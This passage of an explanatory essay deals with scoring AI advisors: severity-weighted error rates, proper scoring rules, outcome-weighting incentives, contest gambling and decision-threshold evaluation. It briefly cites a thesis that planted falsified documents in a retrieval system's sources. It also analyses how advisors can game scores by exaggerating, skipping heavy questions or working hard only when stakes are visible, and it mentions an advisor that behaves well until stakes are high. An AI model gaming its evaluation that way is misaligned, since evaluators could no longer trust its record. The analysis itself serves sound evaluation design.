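*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis from November 2026, shows how to calculate in advance whether weights can make much difference. The thesis tested an AI system on 150 questions about UK building standards. The 93 questions bearing directly on life safety, such as one about the width of an escape stair, had a weight of 3. The 50 questions about compliance or property risk had a weight of 2, and the 7 general questions had a weight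 of 1, so the total weight was 386.

The weighted error rate is the total weight of the questions answered wrongly, divided by the total weight of all the questions answered. It exceeds the ordinary error rate by the most when every error falls on a life-safety question. In that case, each error adds 3/386 to the weighted rate and 1/150 to the ordinary rate, and the ratio of the two rates is

3 × 150/386 = 1.166.

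An error rate of 10 percent could therefore rise to at most 11.7 percent, even if the system failed only on questions where a wrong answer could be fatal.

The weighted error rate was higher than the ordinary rate by an average of only half a percentage point across 97 runs, many of which had falsified documents planted among the system's sources. It was higher in 71 runs, lower in 17 and equal in 9. The margin of error for the difference included zero in 87 of the 95 runs for which he could calculate one. Errors were therefore at most slightly more common on safety-critical questions. He estimates that weighting changed the error rate by about 4 percent of its value, when it could have changed it by about 17 percent.

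The upper limit on the ratio is the largest weight divided by the average weight, so it depends on the mix of questions as well as the weights. With NOHARM's weights of 24, 8 and 1, He's limit would have been only 1.36. Raising the top weight could never have pushed the limit above 150/93, or 1.61, because 62 percent of the questions were in the top group. If there had been 7 life-safety questions and 93 general ones, instead of the reverse, the limit would have been 2.10 with He's weights and 5.45 with NOHARM's.

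A small difference between weighted and unweighted results can therefore mean that errors are spread evenly across groups, or only that the weighting scheme could not have produced a larger difference. Evaluators can calculate this limit before testing, and for HALF it is 1.33. When most questions are in the top group, separate error rates for each group are more informative than a weighted total.

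### How well raters agree about harm

More unequal weights would make the result depend more on the severity ratings, which are not always reliable. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists and a senior trainee consider every wrong option in 169 multiple-choice radiology questions and rate the consequences of choosing it as the diagnosis as low, moderate or high in severity. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.02 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

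Farajiamiri and colleagues report that 72 percent of 572 "incorrect outputs" were of moderate or high severity. These 572 are all the wrong options on the test, three for each of 104 questions and four for each of the other 65, so the figure describes the exam rather than the mistakes AI systems made on it. The researchers kept the severity ratings out of their accuracy scores, which was sensible, since weights based on such ratings would have been close to random.

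Agreement was somewhat better for the building questions. A blind second rating matched the first on 91 of 150 questions (kappa = 0.226), which He reports as a limitation of the weights.

The figures for NOHARM look much better, but they do not correct for chance, and they partly measure agreement about whether an option is appropriate rather than how much harm is at stake. Wu and colleagues report that the three ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5 percent of the appropriate and inappropriate options. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 meet this standard, although they correspond to weights of 1, 8 and 24. Physicians could therefore agree that a patient needed a test while disagreeing widely about the harm of omitting it. Agreement was 84 percent under a stricter standard, which allowed at most one physician to differ from the other two, and only by one point.

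Wu and colleagues handle such disagreements by counting an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise they move it down a level, so two ratings of 9 and one of 8 produce a weight of 8 instead of 24. This prevents one unusually alarmed physician from dominating the score, but it also lets one unusually lenient physician remove two-thirds of the weight from an error that really is severe.

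Differences in the rating task may explain part of the difference between the two medical tests. NOHARM's raters judged specific actions for a specific patient, while the radiologists judged wrong diagnoses, whose harm depends on what treatment follows and whether anyone notices the mistake in time. Farajiamiri and colleagues note that some of their questions, such as technical ones, have no obvious clinical consequence. Raters who have to imagine the clinical decision may well imagine different decisions.

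### Results by level of severity

Evaluators can use severity ratings without choosing any weights. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) did this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, which tested how 21 configurations of AI models respond to bad suggestions, using 61 published hospital cases. Each system received a case along with the reasoning of a fictional clinician who had missed the diagnosis and recommended harmful next steps. Expert clinicians had independently rated the potential harm of those steps as mild, moderate, severe or death, based on World Health Organization definitions.

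On average, the systems repeated 58 percent of the mild steps at least once in 20 attempts, 55 percent of the moderate ones, 41 percent of the severe ones and 32 percent of those that could cause death. In 14 of the 21 configurations, the rate fell with each increase in severity. This is some evidence that AI advisors err less often when the stakes are higher, which Buhl and colleagues hoped would be true of human judges. But it concerns only one kind of error, and a potentially fatal suggestion may be easier to recognize as wrong. The top level also probably contained only 27 steps, since the percentages reported for individual configurations at that level are multiples of 1/27.

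Separating the severity levels also changes how effective some safeguards look. Lopez and colleagues told three of the systems that the clinician was inexperienced or unsure. This cut the repetition of mild and moderate steps by more than 60 percent, but of severe steps by only about a quarter and of potentially fatal steps by about a fifth.

A different safeguard worked best against potentially fatal steps. Keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of a system's 20 attempts reduced the share of such steps from 32 percent to 5 percent, averaged over all 21 configurations. But it also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps that expert clinicians had suggested.

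### From test answers to decisions

All of these tests score answers to prepared questions, using severity levels based on expert opinion. None measures what happened to people who acted on the advice. Wu and colleagues caution that their harm rates are not rates of real clinical events. Their grader often counts an action as omitted when the answer implies it, and a doctor who receives an incomplete answer may order the missing test anyway. A severity rating therefore leaves out part of the consequence weight, the chance that the decision depends on the answer.

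NOHARM's cases come from outpatient care and are mostly puzzling but not urgent. Even a test designed around severe harm can therefore provide little evidence about emergencies.

Wu and colleagues tested conditions closer to real use in a randomized study of 101 American physicians. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked. Severity-weighted scores were higher in both conditions that allowed AI. The gap was wider between physicians who actually used AI and those who did not, but they chose whether to use it, so other differences between them may explain part of it.

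Even with help, the physicians scored below the best AI systems working alone. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with GPT-5.4 per case where they used it, and they often left its good recommendations out of their plans. Adding everything it recommended would have made their plans score higher than either their actual plans or GPT-5.4's. A weight that assumes people follow all the advice they receive would therefore have overstated how much GPT-5.4's good recommendations helped.

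The study still measured written plans, not patients' health, and scored them against the benchmark's expert ratings. If the experts misjudged which omissions were dangerous, physicians and AI systems that shared their view would have scored well anyway. Finding such a mistake would require records of what happened to patients.

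## Weighting questions without rewarding exaggeration

If the outcome decides how much each question counts, an advisor can improve its score by overstating the chance of disaster. Fixing the weights beforehand prevents this.

### Why weights fixed in advance are safe

Suppose an advisor believes that the answer to question i is yes with probability qᵢ, and reports pᵢ. Its expected Brier score on that question is

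qᵢ(1 − pᵢ)² + (1 − qᵢ)pᵢ² = (pᵢ − qᵢ)² + qᵢ(1 − qᵢ).

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is smallest when pᵢ = qᵢ. Multiplying by the weights and adding up gives an expected total of

Σwᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ)² + Σwᵢqᵢ(1 − qᵢ).

The honest report minimizes every term of the first sum, so honesty on every question gives the best expected total. Dividing by the total weight doesn't change this, because the total weight is constant. The result holds even if the questions are related, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

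*Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that forecast prediction markets, uses the Brier score partly because an agent cannot improve its expected score by misstating its beliefs. By contrast, an agent can raise its profits without forecasting any better if it bets heavily on near-certain events.

The proof assumes that each question's weight is the same whether the answer turns out to be yes or no, and that the weight doesn't depend on the forecast. The second assumption could fail if a panel read the forecast before setting the weight.

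The second assumption can also fail when developers use scores to train an AI system. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to forecast news events by rewarding it with proper scores (*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*). They left out a common training step, which divides each reward by the spread of rewards among several answers to the same question, because that spread depends on the forecasts themselves.

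A proper score gives honesty the best expected score, but it doesn't guarantee that a system will learn to be honest. Turtel and colleagues trained copies of the same model on the same questions using five different proper scores. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 11.0 percentage points before training and 4.3 to 9.5 afterward, depending on the score. Their main comparison used one training run per score, so some of the variation may be chance.

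### When the outcome sets the weight

Now let the weight be w₁ if the answer is yes and w₀ if it is no. An advisor that believes the probability of yes is q, and reports p, has an expected weighted score of

w₁q(1 − p)² + w₀(1 − q)p².

Setting the derivative to zero gives w₁q(1 − p) = w₀(1 − q)p, so the best report is

p = w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q)).

If q is 10 percent and the weights w₁ and w₀ are 10 and 1, the advisor does best by reporting 1/1.9, or about 53 percent. Its expected weighted score is then 0.47, compared with 0.82 for an honest 10 percent (lower is better). The best strategy is to multiply the real odds by w₁/w₀, which here turns 1 to 9 into 10 to 9.

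Outcome weighting rewards exaggeration when the two possible errors have different costs, which is also when it is most tempting to use. In the recall example, a missed fault costs $28 million and an unnecessary recall costs $2 million. If we multiply the advisor's score by 28 when the fault turns out to be real and by 2 when it doesn't, an advisor that believes there is a 10 percent chance of a fault does best by reporting 61 percent.

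The consequence weight avoids this by averaging the two losses beforehand (0.1 × 28 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.6) and applying that average whatever happens. The drawback is that a missed fault then counts no more than an equally large error in the other direction. Scores based on decision thresholds can account for that difference and remain proper.

### Outcome weights in disguise

A score can end up weighted by outcome without anyone intending it. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) found an example of this in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site whose best performers could become superforecasters, averaged each forecaster's daily Brier scores over the time a question was open. If the event happened early, the question closed early, and the few forecasts made by then determined the whole score.

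In Sempere and Lawsen's example, an event has a 10 percent chance of happening in two weeks. Otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves as no. The forecast for the first two weeks counts for the whole score if the event happens but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't, so w₁/w₀ is 26. A forecaster who believes 10 percent gets the best expected score by reporting 74 percent. For a 1 percent chance of an event on the first day of a two-year question, Sempere and Lawsen say the best report is 99.86 percent, but their formula gives about 88 percent, which is still far above the forecaster's belief.

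Good Judgment said that it already knew about the problem and that the superforecasters' platform used a proper score. The remedy is to weight each day by its share of the question's planned length. Questions that resolve early then get little weight, which tends to confuse users.

Any record that counts questions as soon as they resolve has a similar flaw while other questions are still open. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster on a question about antitrust lawsuits against technology companies. A yes would soon earn the forecaster many points, while a no would take years to resolve, and by then they probably wouldn't care.

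AI developers often use outcome weights deliberately in training. If only 2 percent of chest scans show a disease, a developer may count each of those scans 49 times as heavily so that they have enough influence on training. By the formula above, the system then learns to report 50 percent for a patient whose real risk is 2 percent. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of methods for balancing rare and common cases, cites several studies in which balanced training produced overestimated risks. It recommends leaving the probabilities unchanged and lowering the threshold for acting on them.

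If the weights are known, a user can try to undo the exaggeration by dividing the reported odds by w₁/w₀. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, developed a method for recovering the real likelihoods and validated it on an AI system that detects pneumonia. But the studies in the review suggest that recalibration cannot always repair the damage. Someone buying an AI advisor should therefore ask whether it was trained with such weights, because if so it may exaggerate even if the buyer's own scoring is proper.

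### The forecaster's dilemma

The extreme case is to judge an advisor only after disasters, which sets w₀ to zero. The advisor then scores best by reporting a 100 percent chance of any disaster that is possible. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named the problem and illustrated it with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes.

Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, with a variance of 1/3, and random noise, with a variance of 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and reports it. A second forecaster always reports zero, the long-run average. A third, the "extremist", knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

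| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is ten times worse overall but scores better on the largest outcomes. Outcomes that large are usually the result of unpredictable noise pushing them up. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast is 0.67 on average, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's is 3.17 on average, which is 1.17 too high.

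Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal when forecasters gave full probability distributions. The reversal disappeared when outcomes were highly predictable, so judging advisors by disasters is most misleading when those disasters are hardest to foresee.

People often judge human experts this way. After the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, which killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the lack of a warning. The scientists won their final appeal in 2015, but cases like this still give experts a reason to warn too often. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, points out that hardly anyone remembers a forecaster's prediction of a financial crisis if the economy does well, but if the crisis happens, the forecaster gets interviews and sells books.

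### Weather models and record heat

The same problem affects comparisons of AI and conventional weather models. Zhang and colleagues concluded in an earlier study that AI models were worse than conventional ones at predicting record heat, cold and wind. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with the main European physics-based model on forecasts for 2022. When they scored only the records that occurred, the physics-based model generally did best, as in the earlier study.

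The physics-based model missed 47 percent of the heat records, while Aurora, an AI model, missed 73 percent. But the physics-based model predicted heat records about 1.5 times as often as they happened, and 65 percent of those predictions were false alarms, compared with 29 percent of Aurora's. On a score that counted both misses and false alarms, the AI models did better at longer range.

That score is also biased, since it can penalize a false alarm three times as much as an equally large miss. Most people facing a heatwave would want misses penalized more. Biegert and colleagues found that the models were about equally informative about extremes and differed mainly in how often they predicted them. A related study, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), corrected each model's forecasts before scoring them and found that AI models were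 the most informative in most settings. The physics-based model's advantage on observed records therefore seems to come mostly from predicting records more often.

### Judging disasters fairly

One remedy is to group cases by forecast rather than by outcome. Suppose an advisor gives each of 200 old dams a 10 percent chance of failing, and 20 fail. Reviewers who look only at the failures will find that the advisor called every one of them unlikely. They have to look at all 200 forecasts to see that the failure rate was the 10 percent the advisor predicted.

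This kind of grouping tests only calibration, so comparing advisors also requires a score. The solution is to set the score's weights in advance, for example by the number of people living below each dam, and to count the dams that held as well as those that burst. Investigators can still study a failure to find out what the advisor overlooked, as long as they don't rank advisors by failures alone.

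To score forecasts of a quantity such as a river's height, an evaluator can ask for the probability that the river will exceed each of many levels and give more weight to the dangerous levels. Each level is a separate yes-or-no question with a fixed weight, so the propriety proof applies. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecaster again ranked first under a score of this kind, and the extremist was far behind.

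Another method converts the forecast into a prediction of how severe an extreme event would be if it happened, then scores that prediction only when such an event occurs. This method is proper, but as Allen (2023) notes in *Weighted scoringRules*, it does not score the predicted chance that the event will happen. A town could use it to judge how well an advisor predicts the depth of a flood, but not whether to believe the advisor's flood warnings.

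Setting weights in advance also requires someone to think of the question before the disaster. If evaluators add questions afterwards because something dramatic happened, they are weighting by outcome again. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by writing each question from information available before the forecast date, but that method doesn't cover a disaster that nobody thought to ask about.

### Skipping the heaviest questions

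Proper scores give an advisor a reason to be honest when it answers, but not necessarily a reason to answer. The more important a difficult question is, the more the advisor gains by declining it, because important questions carry more weight. Suppose its record has a total weight of 1,000 and an average Brier score of 0.05, and its honest forecast on a new question is 30 percent, for an expected score of 0.21. If the question has a weight of 1, answering barely changes the average. If the weight is 500, answering raises the expected average to 0.10, which is twice as bad.

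Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with an average score of 0.09 should skip every question with a probability between 10 and 90 percent, even if the forecaster knows that probability exactly. If the average is 0.04, any forecast between 20 and 80 percent will make it worse, whatever the outcome.

The simplest countermeasure is to require an AI advisor to answer every question. This is practical when answering takes little compute, and an advisor that knows nothing about a question can report the base rate. But the advisor then gets no credit for recognizing that a question should go to a specialist, which is a valuable skill when stakes are high. Evaluators also can't enforce the rule outside a test, where users choose what to ask and the advisor may refuse.

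A milder version fills each gap with a default forecast d, such as the median of other forecasters. If the advisor's real belief is q, skipping gives an expected score of (d − q)² + q(1 − q), while an honest answer gives q(1 − q), so answering honestly is never worse in expectation. However, an advisor can skip every question and receive the crowd's record, so readers also need to know what share of the total weight comes from questions the advisor answered itself.

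Rewarding the number of answers creates the opposite problem. One co-author, then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, thought someone could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community's median on every question.

### Working only where the weight is

Suppose an extra hour of computing costs $10 and improves the expected Brier score by 0.02 on any question. If the advisor's developer earns $100 for each weighted point, the hour is worth buying only for questions with a weight above 5, and the advisor will answer the rest quickly.

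To some extent, this is what weights are for. The documentation for the forecasting software scoringrules, *Weighted scoring rules*, quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's view that a score should make people "work hardest at what the questioner most wants to know". The difficulty is that the advisor's results on heavily weighted questions then show how well it does when it knows that a lot is at stake. A user who asks an important question in passing may get the quick answer instead. (An advisor that deliberately behaves well until the stakes are high is a more serious problem.)

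Keeping the weights secret until the advisor has answered would make it spread its effort more evenly, but it might then do too little work on the questions that matter most. Secrecy also works poorly when the stakes are obvious, since any capable language model can guess that a question about a dam counts for more than one about a football match. Users would also have to trust that nobody changed the weights afterwards, although an evaluator could deposit a sealed list with a third party before asking the questions.

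Tichy argues that people who use forecasts should disclose how they evaluate them. That advice mainly concerns single-number forecasts, where the best number to report depends on the measure. If an advisor states probabilities and is graded with a proper score, its best report is the same whatever fixed weight a question has, so it doesn't need to know the weight to report honestly.

However, a secret weight can still reward exaggeration if it is correlated with the outcome. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) imagine multiplying one forecaster's reward by another's forecast. If the other forecaster is always right, the first earns nothing when the event doesn't happen, so the first should always say 100 percent.

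The consequence weight can have the same flaw, because it depends on the panel's own estimate of the probability. Suppose the panel in the heater example has seen a laboratory report that the advisor has not. Such a report leads the panel to put the chance of a fault at 50 percent one time in nine, for a weight of 15, and at 5 percent otherwise, for a weight of 3.3. An advisor that knows only the overall chance of 10 percent should expect an average weight of about 9.8 if the fault is real and 4.0 if it is not. It therefore scores best on average by reporting 21 percent rather than 10. The panel can prevent this by basing secret weights only on information that the advisor also has. It could also disclose the weight, although this would hint at the report's contents.

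### Gambling for first place

If only the highest-ranked advisor gets a prize, a contract or most of the users, each advisor's aim is to come first rather than to have a good expected score. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters who put the chance of an event at 80 and 90 percent. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event does not happen, which they consider 20 percent likely. If they instead report more than 90 percent, they win if the event happens, which they consider 80 percent likely.

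This happens in practice. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games with statistical models said that he had also modelled his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of winning a prize.

The incentive to exaggerate is greatest when there are few questions. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which a forecaster who knew the true probabilities faced 30 others. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5 percent of the time with honest forecasts and 17.3 percent of the time when distorting two of them. Distorting a single forecast helped much less once there were about ten questions.

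Very unequal weights bring the problem back even in a long record. Suppose ten equally good advisors answer 100 questions with a weight of 1 and one question with a weight of 1,000, and they all believe the chance of yes on the heavy question is 30 percent. If all are honest, each has a 10 percent chance of coming first. If one says 100 percent on the heavy question instead, it will come first whenever the answer is yes, so its chance triples to 30 percent. But its expected Brier score on that question, the most important one, worsens from 0.21 to 0.70. A developer that enters two versions of its advisor, one saying 100 percent and the other 0 percent, is certain to win.

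The countermeasure is to make rewards linear in the score, so that a given improvement earns the same amount whatever the advisor's rank. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) builds on a scheme of this kind for AI agents. Each agent stakes a sum and gains or loses that sum multiplied by the difference between its score and the stake-weighted average. The gains and losses cancel out, so the organizer doesn't have to fund them. When the organizer does fund a linear scheme, however, part of the money goes to mediocre advisors, and close rivals earn nearly the same amount, which gives them little reason to work harder.

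When there is only one prize, a lottery can make each advisor's chance of winning linear in its score. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without a random element can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. In their lottery, each of n advisors starts with a 1/n chance of winning, which rises or falls depending on how the advisor's score compares with the average of the others' scores. To weight questions by consequence, the organizer can draw one question at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and run the lottery on that question.

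The drawback is that the best advisor usually loses, because its chance of winning can never exceed 2/n, or 20 percent with ten advisors. Witkowski and colleagues' second method runs a separate lottery on every question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With many independent questions, the best advisor becomes almost certain to win. But if the lotteries counted by weight and one question held most of the total weight, that single lottery would decide the prize, and the best advisor's chance would again be at most 2/n.

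Changing the official prize also does little if the real reward is reputation. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping the winners anonymous, but a track record is meant to help people choose an advisor, and hiding the winners would defeat that purpose. An evaluator could instead publish broad grades and give the same grade to advisors whose scores are within the margin of error. Coming first would then matter less, though an advisor just below a boundary would still have a reason to gamble.

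## Scoring a forecast by the decisions it would support

A consequence weight multiplies every error on a question by the same number, but two errors on one question can have very different consequences. Suppose a flood is 3 percent likely. An advisor who says 0.5 percent may persuade a town to leave its flood barriers in storage. An advisor who says 50 percent is much further from the truth, but may lead the town to put the barriers up, as it would have done with a forecast of 3 percent.

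### Which errors change the decision

Suppose protection costs C and prevents a loss of L. Acting costs C whatever happens, while doing nothing costs pL on average, where p is the chance of the event. Acting is better when pL is greater than C, so the decision threshold, the probability above which the user should act, is

c = C/L.

A mistaken yes has consequence weight F = C and a mistaken no has weight M = L − C, so the threshold is F/(F + M). This is 10 percent for the umbrella and 6.7 percent for the heater recall. The meteorologist Anders Ångström analysed weather warnings in terms of the consequences of these two errors in 1922, and medical researchers later reached the same idea independently.

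Now let protection cost 1 and the loss be 100, so the threshold is 1 percent, and let the true chance be 3 percent.

| Forecast | Decision | Expected loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Do nothing | 3 | 0.029725 |
| 3% | Protect | 1 | 0.029100 |
| 50% | Protect | 1 | 0.250000 |

The lowest forecast triples the user's loss, although its expected Brier score is only 0.000625 worse than the correct forecast's. The highest forecast's expected score is worse by about 350 times that amount, but using that forecast does not increase the user's loss.

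For a single user, then, a forecast only has to be on the correct side of the user's decision threshold, c. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a forecaster can be badly calibrated almost everywhere and still support the best decisions, as long as events are more likely than c when the forecast is above c and less likely than c when it is below.

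This suggests scoring the decision directly. In the heater example, the advisor would lose 28 points if it forecasts less than 6.7 percent and the fault is real, 2 points if it forecasts more and there is no fault, and nothing otherwise. An advisor that believes the chance is 10 percent expects to lose 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points with any forecast above the threshold and 0.1 × 28 = 2.8 points with any below it. It therefore cannot do better than reporting 10 percent, whereas its best report was 61 percent when the Brier score was multiplied by 28 or 2. The penalties still depend on the outcome, but they don't reward exaggeration because the threshold is the probability at which the two expected penalties are equal. If the threshold were 50 percent and the penalties stayed the same, the advisor would again do best to exaggerate.

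If each question has its own penalties and threshold, the total score is what a user who always followed the advisor would have lost through wrong decisions. The score therefore already reflects differences in stakes between questions.

### Proper scores as mixtures of decisions

The Brier score may seem to have nothing to do with costs, but it is an average over decisions like these. To see this, scale the two penalties so that they add up to 1. A user with threshold c then charges the forecast c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss. Call this charge S_c(p, y), where p is the forecast and y is the outcome. In *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), the statistician Mark Schervish showed that, under mild technical conditions, every proper scoring rule has the form

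S(p, y) = ∫₀¹ S_c(p, y) w(c) dc,

where w(c) is the weight that the rule gives to users with threshold c. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea back to a 1966 paper by Shuford and colleagues, and compares it loosely to breaking a signal down into simple waves.

If the event happens, a forecast of p misleads everyone whose threshold is between p and 1, since they did not act. If it does not happen, the forecast misleads everyone whose threshold is below p. The score is therefore

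∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) w(c) dc if the event happens, and ∫₀ᵖ c w(c) dc if it does not.

With the constant weight w(c) = 2, these integrals are (1 − p)² and p², which give the Brier score. With w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), they are −ln p and −ln(1 − p), which give the logarithmic score, the other common proper score. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

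The formula explains the tiny difference in the flood example. Forecasts of 0.5 and 3 percent lead to different decisions only for users with thresholds between those numbers, who make up a fortieth of the scale. A user in that range loses 0.03 − c on average by following the lower forecast, and

∫ 2(0.03 − c) dc, taken from 0.005 to 0.03, is 0.000625.

The Brier score gives the town with a 1 percent threshold for acting no more weight than any other user, and most of the other users would make the same decision with either forecast.

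The logarithmic score gives a threshold of 1 percent a weight of 101 and a threshold of 50 percent a weight of 4. It penalizes the 0.5 percent forecast by 0.029, about 23 times as much as it penalizes a forecast of 50 percent when the truth is 52.5 percent. The Brier score penalizes these two errors equally. On the logarithmic score, thresholds from 0.1 to 1 percent count about as much in total as those from 1 to 10 percent. Users have low thresholds when they can prevent a large loss at little expense, so the logarithmic score gives more weight to rare, damaging events. It also gives more weight to thresholds near 100 percent, where acting by mistake is the more damaging error.

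This emphasis has no natural limit. If an advisor says 0 percent and the event happens, its logarithmic score is infinite, and its average stays infinite however well it does later. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) quotes the view that using this score treats such a forecast as "an unforgivable sin". Evaluators often soften the penalty. Turtel and colleagues moved every forecast into the range from 0.1 to 99.9 percent, which caps the penalty at about 6.9. In effect, they ignored users for whom one error is more than about a thousand times as harmful as the other.

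Accuracy is the opposite extreme. It puts all its weight on a threshold of 50 percent, so it suits only users for whom false positives and false negatives are equally bad. It is still the most common choice. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. At two of the three, more than half of the papers that tested yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy, while fewer than 15 percent used a proper score such as the Brier score.

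Two ways of combining advice can also score the same on accuracy but lead to different decisions. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) has an example in which two sources give probabilities of 30 and 80 percent. Averaging them gives 55 percent, while multiplying their odds, which is right for independent evidence when the starting odds were even, gives 63 percent. An accuracy score counts both results as a yes, but a user with a threshold of 60 percent would act only on the second.

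### Scoring for a known range of thresholds

Any non-negative weights w(c) produce a proper score, so an evaluator who knows roughly which thresholds users act on can give the others zero weight. In 2017, Assel and colleagues complained that the Brier score averages over thresholds no clinician would use. Flores, Schiff and colleagues responded by developing a simple way to leave those thresholds out.

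The evaluator chooses a range from a to b, moves any forecast outside it to the nearer end, and calculates the Brier score as usual. The evaluator then subtracts the score that a perfect forecast would get after the same adjustment. With p* and y* for the adjusted forecast and outcome, the result is

(y − p*)² − (y − y*)².

Dividing by 2(b − a) gives the average loss for users whose thresholds are spread evenly over the range. In the flood example, if protection costs between 0.5 and 2, the range is 0.5 to 2 percent. The forecasts of 3 and 50 percent both become 2 percent and score the same. The forecast of 0.5 percent scores 0.000525 worse. Dividing that by 0.03 and multiplying by the loss of 100 gives 1.75, which is the difference between the average cost of doing nothing, 3, and the average cost of protection, 1.25.

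Choosing a range of thresholds is easier than choosing a single one. According to Flores and colleagues, a threshold is too low if the harms of treatment would outweigh any realistic benefit, and too high if no patient would demand that much certainty before acting.

One test of the method concerned breast cancer prevention, where guidelines recommend the drug tamoxifen above a certain risk but disagree about whether that risk is 1.66, 2 or 3 percent. The test compared four models, one of them trained with a 2 percent threshold in mind. That model had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for each of the others, but the best score when the range was restricted to thresholds from 1.66 to 3 percent, 0.000545 compared with 0.000662.

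The reversal is real, but the other three models were weak. By the same formula, giving the drug to every patient would have scored at most about 0.000624, which is better than any of those three. The winning model also beat that simple policy, but by a smaller margin than it beat the other models.

A restricted score is also proper only in the weaker sense that an honest forecast never has a worse expected score than a dishonest one. An advisor that believes 3 percent can say 50 percent without lowering its expected score, and a user with a threshold of 10 percent will then act when they shouldn't. The score for an advisor with varied users therefore needs some weight on every threshold.

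When users change their decisions only at a few fixed probabilities, the evaluator can put all the weight on those probabilities. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology issues thunderstorm outlooks in three categories, with boundaries at 9.5 and 29.5 percent. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024) compared the bureau's automated probabilities with its official ones, which meteorologists produce by editing the automated ones. In next-day forecasts over tropical waters, the official probabilities had the better Brier score, but the automated ones did marginally better on a score that gave weight only to the two boundaries.

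The meteorologists had often capped their forecasts just below 30 percent to match the outlook. This helped users with thresholds of 30 percent or more but hurt those with thresholds in the twenties. If the upper boundary had been 35 percent, the official forecasts would have scored better however the evaluators divided the weight between the two boundaries.

### When nobody knows the users' costs

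An advisor's million users don't all act at the same probability threshold, and its developer usually doesn't know how bad each kind of error would be for them. An evaluator who chooses a range of thresholds on their behalf may be guessing. One could conclude that scoring by decisions is impractical, and that the Brier score is fairest because it weights all thresholds equally.

But equal weights also assume that as many users have thresholds between 50 and 60 percent as between 0 and 10 percent, which is implausible for subjects such as floods and cancer. A better reply is to publish the results for every threshold. A Murphy diagram plots a forecaster's average penalty S_c against c, so users can find the result at their own threshold without revealing that threshold to anyone. If one advisor's curve is lower everywhere, that advisor is at least as good on every proper score, and nobody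 needs to agree on weights. If the curves cross, which advisor does better depends on the proper score used.

One language model's forecasts can be more useful than another's at some decision thresholds and less useful at others. In *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025), four models forecast rain and the price of Bitcoin. On one set of rain questions, Qwen-Plus was better for users with thresholds below about 50 percent, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was better for users with higher thresholds. Gemini had the better Brier score, 0.232 compared with 0.252, but someone who needed to act on small risks would have been better off with Qwen.

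For a developer who must choose one of two models for everybody, Feng and colleagues propose comparing the largest advantage each model could have over the other in any decision problem. Payoffs are scaled so that the outcome never changes the payoff of an action by more than 1. They prove that the largest advantage always occurs in a decision with a single threshold, so searching along the curves is enough to find it. Gemini's largest advantage over Qwen was 0.215, at a threshold of 65 percent, and Qwen's over Gemini was 0.082, at 23 percent. On a set of Bitcoin questions, Gemini and GPT-4o mini had nearly identical Brier scores, 0.284 and 0.283, but their largest advantages over each other were 0.118 and 0.042.

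These three models were poor forecasters. A forecast of 50 percent on every question would have scored 0.25, better than Qwen on rain and both models on Bitcoin. Conflicts as large as the one over rain were also unusual. In more than 80 percent of the 60 comparisons, at least one of the two models was never more than about 0.05 behind the other at any threshold.

Choosing the model with the larger maximum advantage still ignores how many users are at each threshold and how much they stand to lose. If most users are deciding whether to guard against small risks, Qwen could be the better choice despite its smaller maximum. A survey of users' thresholds and potential losses would settle that, and even a rough one would be better than assuming that thresholds are evenly spread.

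### Language models and agents

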